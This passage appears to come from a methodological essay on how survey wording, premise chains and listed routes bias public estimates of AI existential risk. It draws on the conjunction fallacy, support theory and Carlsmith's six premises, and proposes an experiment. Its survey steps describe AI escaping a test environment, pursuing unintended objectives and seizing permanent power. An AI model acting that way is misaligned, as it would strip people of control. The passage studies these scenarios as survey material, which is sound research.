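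*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which surveyed the audience at a Harvard book talk, describes public understanding of existential risk from AI as an emerging area of study. Surveys can show how common a belief is once researchers know which beliefs to ask about. One of the 71 scenarios that Brauner and colleagues used was "AI considers humans as a threat", which is close to the invented speaker's third remark. Of two people who rate it as likely, one might imagine a machine that wakes up and hates us, and the other a machine that has worked out that people could switch it off. Only the first would have the misconception, but their ratings would be the same.

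## How showing people the stages changes their judgements

Interviewees never see the expert diagram, but the later questionnaire and message show people parts of it. The questionnaire might ask how likely each stage of a pathway is, and the message might be a brochure that explains the stages in order. Either could change how likely readers think the catastrophe is without giving them new facts. Psychologists have found that spelling out an event can raise or lower its judged probability, depending on how the researcher does it.

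### Details that make a story more believable

Two events can't be more probable together than either is alone:

P(A and B) ≤ P(A).

People commit the conjunction fallacy when they judge two things together to be more likely than one of them alone. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, demonstrated it with a description of Linda, an outspoken woman of 31 who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about social justice. Busemeyer, Franco and Pothos (2018), in *Quantum Probability Explanations for Probability Judgment 'Errors'*, report that 85 percent of 142 people thought Linda was more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller.

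On Tversky and Kahneman's account, people judge how well a description fits instead of counting the possibilities it covers. Linda sounds like a feminist, so adding feminism improves the fit. A narrower category can also seem more common than a broader one when its examples come to mind more easily. One group of students estimated how many seven-letter words ending in "ing" they would find in four pages of a novel, and another group estimated how many seven-letter words had "n" as their sixth letter. The median estimates were 13.4 for the first group and 4.7 for the second, even though every seven-letter word ending in "ing" has "n" as its sixth letter.

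The conjunction fallacy also affects forecasts. The essay *Conjunction Fallacy* describes an experiment in which one group judged the chance that two countries would suspend diplomatic relations, and another judged the chance of both an invasion and a suspension. Each group saw only one statement, so nobody could have read the first as "a suspension without an invasion". Adding the invasion still made the forecast seem more plausible. In a similar example from Busemeyer and colleagues, people thought that a cigarette tax rise and a fall in smoking were more likely to happen together than a fall in smoking was to happen at all.

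Each stage in a pathway to AI catastrophe gives a reason to expect the next. As a result, "AI permanently takes control" may seem less likely than "companies race to release untested AI, and it permanently takes control", although the second can't happen without the first.

The size of the error depends on the events. Busemeyer and colleagues report average judgements from an experiment by Gavanski and Roskos-Ewoldsen. When one event seemed likely (77 percent) and the other unlikely (23 percent), people put the chance of both at 38 percent, which is higher than their figure for the unlikely event alone. When both seemed unlikely (28 and 19 percent), they put the chance of both at 18 percent, which is not an error because it is lower than either figure. Many AI pathways resemble the first case because they combine an event that is easy to believe in, such as a race between companies, with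 one that is not, such as a permanent loss of control.

The error is also larger when people judge the combined event before its parts, and more common when they rank statements than when they rate each one. A questionnaire should therefore ask people to rate each statement, and ask about the combined event last.

### Listing the routes to an event

Adding that Linda is a feminist narrows the event. A questionnaire can also list the ways an event could happen without narrowing it. If the list changes how likely people think the event is, the change is an unpacking effect. In an example that Busemeyer and colleagues cite, people thought death by homicide was less likely than death by homicide by an acquaintance or a stranger, although both descriptions cover the same deaths.

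In Tversky and Koehler's support theory (1994), this happens because people judge the description of an event rather than the event itself. Listing the components draws attention to possibilities they would otherwise overlook. By this reasoning, "a catastrophe caused by AI" should seem less likely than "a catastrophe caused by AI that escapes control, by people who misuse it, or in some other way".

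But the effect can reverse. Busemeyer and colleagues report that an event seems less likely when its description names an unlikely component and groups the rest together. A survey that asked about "an uprising of household robots, or any other catastrophe caused by AI" might get lower estimates than one that asked only about "a catastrophe caused by AI", because readers picture the robots even though "any other" covers every serious route.

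The way a question presents the alternatives to an event also affects people's judgements. People gave a higher probability to "Sunday will be hotter than any other day next week" than to "the hottest day next week will be Sunday", perhaps because the second wording makes them think of seven candidates. A researcher should expect a similar difference between asking whether AI will be deadlier than any other technology this century and asking whether the deadliest technology this century will be AI.

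Leaving a route out creates the opposite problem. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed people fault trees for a car that won't start, some with whole branches missing. People who saw a shortened tree should have assigned the missing causes to "all other problems", but they barely noticed the omissions.

In an invented example about AI, people who see all the routes might give 5 percent to misalignment, 3 percent to misuse, 4 percent to structural risks and 1 percent to anything else, for a total of 13 percent. If the researcher removes misuse from the list, the figure for anything else should rise to 4 percent. If people don't notice the omission, that figure stays at 1 percent and the total falls to 10. The researcher might then report that the public is less worried, when the total fell only because the questionnaire left out misuse, such as terrorism.

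### Noise as a rival explanation

Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, think people do follow the rules of probability, but with random errors. In their model, someone estimates a probability by counting the remembered cases in which the event happened, and misreads each case with probability d. If the event's true share of her memories is P, her average estimate is

P × (1 − d) + (1 − P) × d = P + d − 2dP.

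Misreading cases pulls a person's probability estimates towards 50 percent. She overestimates the probability of a rare event because most cases don't contain it, and she can misread some of those as cases that do.

This can make the parts of an event add up to more than the whole. If an event divides into n parts that can't happen together, the average estimates for the parts add up to (n − 1) × d more than the average estimate for the whole. Suppose the correct figures are 10 percent for a catastrophe and 4, 3 and 3 percent for three routes to it, and d is 5 percent. On average, the person will give the catastrophe 14 percent, but her figures for the routes will add up to 24 percent. This gap appears even if nobody has drawn her attention to anything, because she makes the same kind of error three times instead of once.

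Costello and Watts tested the model by combining people's estimates in a way that should cancel the errors:

P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B).

Probability theory requires this to equal zero, and in their experiments the average was very close to zero even though the separate estimates were biased. This result is hard to explain if people ignore the rules of probability altogether.

Under the simple model, at most half of people should commit the conjunction fallacy, but 85 percent did in the Linda problem. Costello and Watts reply that the Linda problem has other flaws, and that experiments which control for them find rates of 10 to 50 percent. That answers the objection about rates, but the model also conflicts with findings about average estimates. Under the model, the average estimate for two events happening together can't be higher than the average for either alone, yet Gavanski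 and Roskos-Ewoldsen found 38 percent for a pair and 23 percent for one of its members. The average also shouldn't change when a question describes the same event in different words, but it did in the homicide example.

Noise is therefore a good reason not to add up people's answers about separate routes, but it probably isn't the only reason wording matters. The model also doesn't cover the conditional probabilities that a premise chain requires.

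### Multiplying the steps

When a questionnaire asks about required steps instead of alternative routes, the researcher multiplies the answers. Six steps at 90 percent each give a combined probability of 53 percent. Lowering each answer to 80 percent roughly halves the result, to 26 percent.

The multiple-stage fallacy is the supposed tendency to underestimate an event's probability after splitting it into many required steps. Jeff Kaufman's blog post *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* quotes three reasons for this from Eliezer Yudkowsky. When judging a step, people don't fully take into account that the earlier steps have happened, they overlook other ways of reaching the step, and they prefer probabilities near the middle of the scale. Yudkowsky's main example was Nate Silver's forecast that Donald Trump would have to survive six stages to win the Republican nomination.

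An invented example shows how much the first reason can matter. Suppose AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control. If it is hard, each of six steps towards catastrophe has a 90 percent chance, and if it is easy, each has a 10 percent chance. At the outset, each step has a 50 percent chance overall, and multiplying six of those chances gives 1.6 percent. But the chance of all six is about 27 percent, because they will probably all happen if AI is hard to control. Once two steps have happened, it is 99 percent certain that AI is hard to control, so the third step has an 89 percent chance. A respondent who still gives the third step 50 percent has ignored the words "assuming the earlier steps have happened".

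Nate Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, applies the criticism to Carlsmith's six premises. Someone who tries to sound reasonably uncertain about each of n steps will end up near 1 in 2ⁿ, which is 1.6 percent for six steps and 12.5 percent for three. Carlsmith's 5 percent falls between these figures, and Soares worries that the method produced it. The similarity is weak evidence for this, since Carlsmith gave a reason for each probability and they ranged from 40 to 95 percent. Soares's own estimates are stronger evidence, because he was on guard against the effect and still got a lower figure with more premises, 69 percent with six (estimated quickly) compared with 77 percent with three.

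Soares also recommends writing out what survival would require. In his example, humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem, and a competent research culture. Multiplying their probabilities of 50, 75 and 60 percent gives a 22.5 percent chance of survival. Carlsmith replied that people might survive even if one or more of these were missing. If they had an even chance in those cases, the overall chance of survival would rise to 61 percent. Listing too many requirements for survival can therefore exaggerate the danger.

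A list of alternative routes can mislead in a similar way. The forum post *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage fallacy* concerns arguments that add up many ways for something to happen. If a survey lists ten separate routes that each deserve 1 percent, and people give each one 3 percent, the total is 30 percent instead of 10.

### In defence of steps

Kaufman thinks working through the steps is still better than guessing the overall probability directly. Yudkowsky had used Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing people in the hope of reviving them) would work as one example of the fallacy. Kaufman points out that he made each probability conditional on the earlier steps. But he admits that it is hard to imagine having really seen those steps happen, and that his first version had so many "other" categories that together they gave a 75 percent chance of failure.

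He also notes that businesses often estimate what share of potential customers will complete each step towards a purchase, and says this works much better than guessing the final share. But businesses can check those estimates against past customers, while a respondent who gives a probability for each stage of an AI catastrophe has nothing to check it against.

Carlsmith replies that using too few premises can hide how much a claim requires. He gives the example of someone who wins the lottery and then, on New Year's Day, gets hit by lightning while a shark is eating them. People who judge this as a single event might miss how many unlikely things it combines. He thinks an argument should have as many premises as there are claims that people can reasonably doubt separately. If a common cause links several of them, that cause should be a separate premise.

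That advice supports showing people a causal diagram instead of a bare list of steps, because seeing a shared cause, such as competition, gives them a reason to expect careless testing and careless release together.

Carlsmith also tried rewording his argument. The positive versions ask for the probability that each step won't happen, given that the earlier ones did.

| Version | Probabilities | Implied risk |
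|---|---|---|
| Six steps to catastrophe | 65, 80, 40, 65, 40, 95% | About 5% |
| Three steps to catastrophe | 65, 35, 20% | About 5% |
| Three ways to avoid it | 35, 65, 80% | About 5% |
| Six ways to avoid it | 35, 20, 60, 35, 60, 5% | About 5% |

Carlsmith thinks this agreement does little to rule out bias, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the six premises and deliberately made the versions consistent with one another. Soares adds that the positive versions don't address his criticism. Any one of the six ways to avoid catastrophe is enough, so answering 50 percent to each would put the chance of survival at 63 in 64, which is the same 1.6 percent risk. A fairer test would give each version to different people who hadn't seen the others.

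### Why medians don't settle it

The superforecasters' direct estimate was 1 percent, five times the 0.2 percent implied by their medians for the six premises. We'd expect this gap if the steps had pushed the product too low, so the comparison seems at first to test whether they did.

It isn't proof, because medians need not multiply even when every forecaster is perfectly consistent. Here are three invented forecasters and two steps:

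| Forecaster | Step 1 | Step 2, given step 1 | Both steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| Second | 90% | 10% | 9% |
| Third | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| Median | 10% | 10% | 9% |

Each forecaster has multiplied correctly, but the medians for the two steps multiply to 1 percent, while the median for both steps together is 9 percent. With other numbers, the product of the medians could be higher than the median for both steps together.

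In answer to other questions from the same project, the superforecasters put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 40 percent, and the chance that AGI then escapes control and causes an existential catastrophe by 2200 at 6 percent. These multiply to 2.4 percent, twelve times the product for the six premises. That difference doesn't isolate the effect of using fewer steps either, because the two-step version allows another 130 years and asks about a different kind of AI.

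To look for bias, a researcher would have to compare the product of each forecaster's stage probabilities with that forecaster's direct estimate. Good Judgment asked reviewers whether the two differed and in which direction. Their answers are a better way to check for bias than the medians, although forecasters who have just multiplied their probabilities may adjust their direct estimates to match.

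### How far one talk can move people

A message can also change people's views through its arguments, and a researcher needs some idea of how much. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports on a Harvard book talk in March 2026. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes on why advanced AI could cause human extinction, then answered a moderator's objections and the audience's questions. Among the 89 people who completed surveys before and after, the median estimate of the risk of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment rose from 50 to 70 percent.

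The rise looks larger than it was because the median could move only in jumps. People chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60 percent and 60–80 percent, and the study used the middle of each. The mean rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent, and 61 percent of people chose the same range both times.

The study had no control group, so it can't show how much of the change came from the arguments. Some people may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, who co-wrote the study, or may have answered differently just because they had thought about the question for an hour. People who attend such a talk are also unlikely to be typical of the public. The result is still useful for judging the size of other effects. If a questionnaire's format alone shifted the average by six points, its effect would be about as large as the talk's.

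### An experiment on stages and routes

A direct test would randomly assign members of the public to different versions of a question about the same outcome. It should test required steps and alternative routes separately, because showing people one should have the opposite effect to showing them the other.

The first part asks about a misalignment catastrophe: by 2070, AI systems pursuing objectives that nobody intended have permanently taken power from nearly everyone. Six things must happen for this to come true:

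1. Somebody builds an AI system capable of taking power from people.
2. The system operates outside its test environment, after a release or an escape.
3. It pursues objectives that nobody intended.
4. It tries to gain power over people.
5. It takes power from nearly everyone.
6. People never get that power back.

Unlike Carlsmith's premises, these steps leave out no route to the outcome, because it can't happen without all of them.

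The second part uses the outcome from the joint diagram, that AI causes the death of at least a tenth of the world's population or a permanent loss of control, again by 2070. The nine groups would see these versions:

| Group | Outcome | Version |
|---|---|---|
| A | Misalignment | One plain question |
| B | Misalignment | One question that tells all six steps as a story |
| C | Misalignment | Three questions, each covering two steps |
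| D | Misalignment | Six questions, one for each step |
| E | Any AI catastrophe | One plain question |
| F | Any AI catastrophe | One question that names misalignment, misuse, structural risks "or any other way" |
| G | Any AI catastrophe | One question that names an uprising of household robots "or any other way" |
| H | Any AI catastrophe | Separate questions about the three routes and "any other way" |
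| I | Any AI catastrophe | The same as H, without misuse |

In groups C and D, the researcher tells people to assume, for every question after the first, that the earlier steps have happened. In groups H and I, people assign each possible catastrophe to its main cause, so the researcher can add the answers without counting any catastrophe twice.

Each theory predicts a different pattern:

| Theory | Predicted result |
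|---|---|
| Conjunction fallacy | B is higher than A |
| Support theory | F is higher than E, and the total for H is higher still |
| Reversal with an unlikely component | G is lower than E |
| Missing branches | "Any other way" is hardly higher in I than in H, so the total for I is lower |
| Noise | A equals B, and E, F and G are equal, but the total for H is higher than E |
| Multiple-stage fallacy | D is lower than C, and C is lower than A |

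The last prediction needs another check, because noise could produce the same order. Suppose Costello and Watts's formula also applied to conditional questions, which they don't claim. With d at 5 percent, someone whose true figure for each step was 60 percent would then give about 9 percent in group A, 5 percent in C and 4 percent in D. To separate the two explanations, half of group D could, before each question, write a few sentences about what the world would be like if the earlier steps had happened. Their answers should rise if people had been failing to take those steps into account, but noise gives no reason to expect a rise.

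Everyone in C and D should also give a direct estimate at the end, so the researcher can compare the two figures for each person instead of relying on medians. To measure the effect of response format, the researcher could have half of each group choose from ranges like those in the Harvard survey and half type a number, including answers such as "1 in 10,000". The lowest range in the Harvard survey was "under 5 percent", which the study counted as 2.5 percent even for someone who thought the risk was one in a million.

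If individual answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, about 270 people per group would give an 80 percent chance of detecting a six-point difference between two groups. The nine groups together would need about 2,450 people, and testing the response formats or the writing task separately would require more people.

A study could measure people's understanding of causes as well as their probability estimates. Before and after the main questions, people could explain in their own words how AI might cause a catastrophe, and coders could match their answers to the joint diagram. A format might help people understand the role of competition without changing their average probability estimate, or raise that estimate without teaching them anything about causes. Asking again a month later would show whether either change lasted.

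The experiment could show that people give different answers in two formats, but not which answers are closer to the truth. To test accuracy, researchers would have to use the same formats on events whose outcomes they could soon check, such as whether a bill will pass each stage of a legislature within a year. Even a format that led to accurate answers about bills might work less well for AI, because people have watched many bills fail and have never seen an AI catastrophe.
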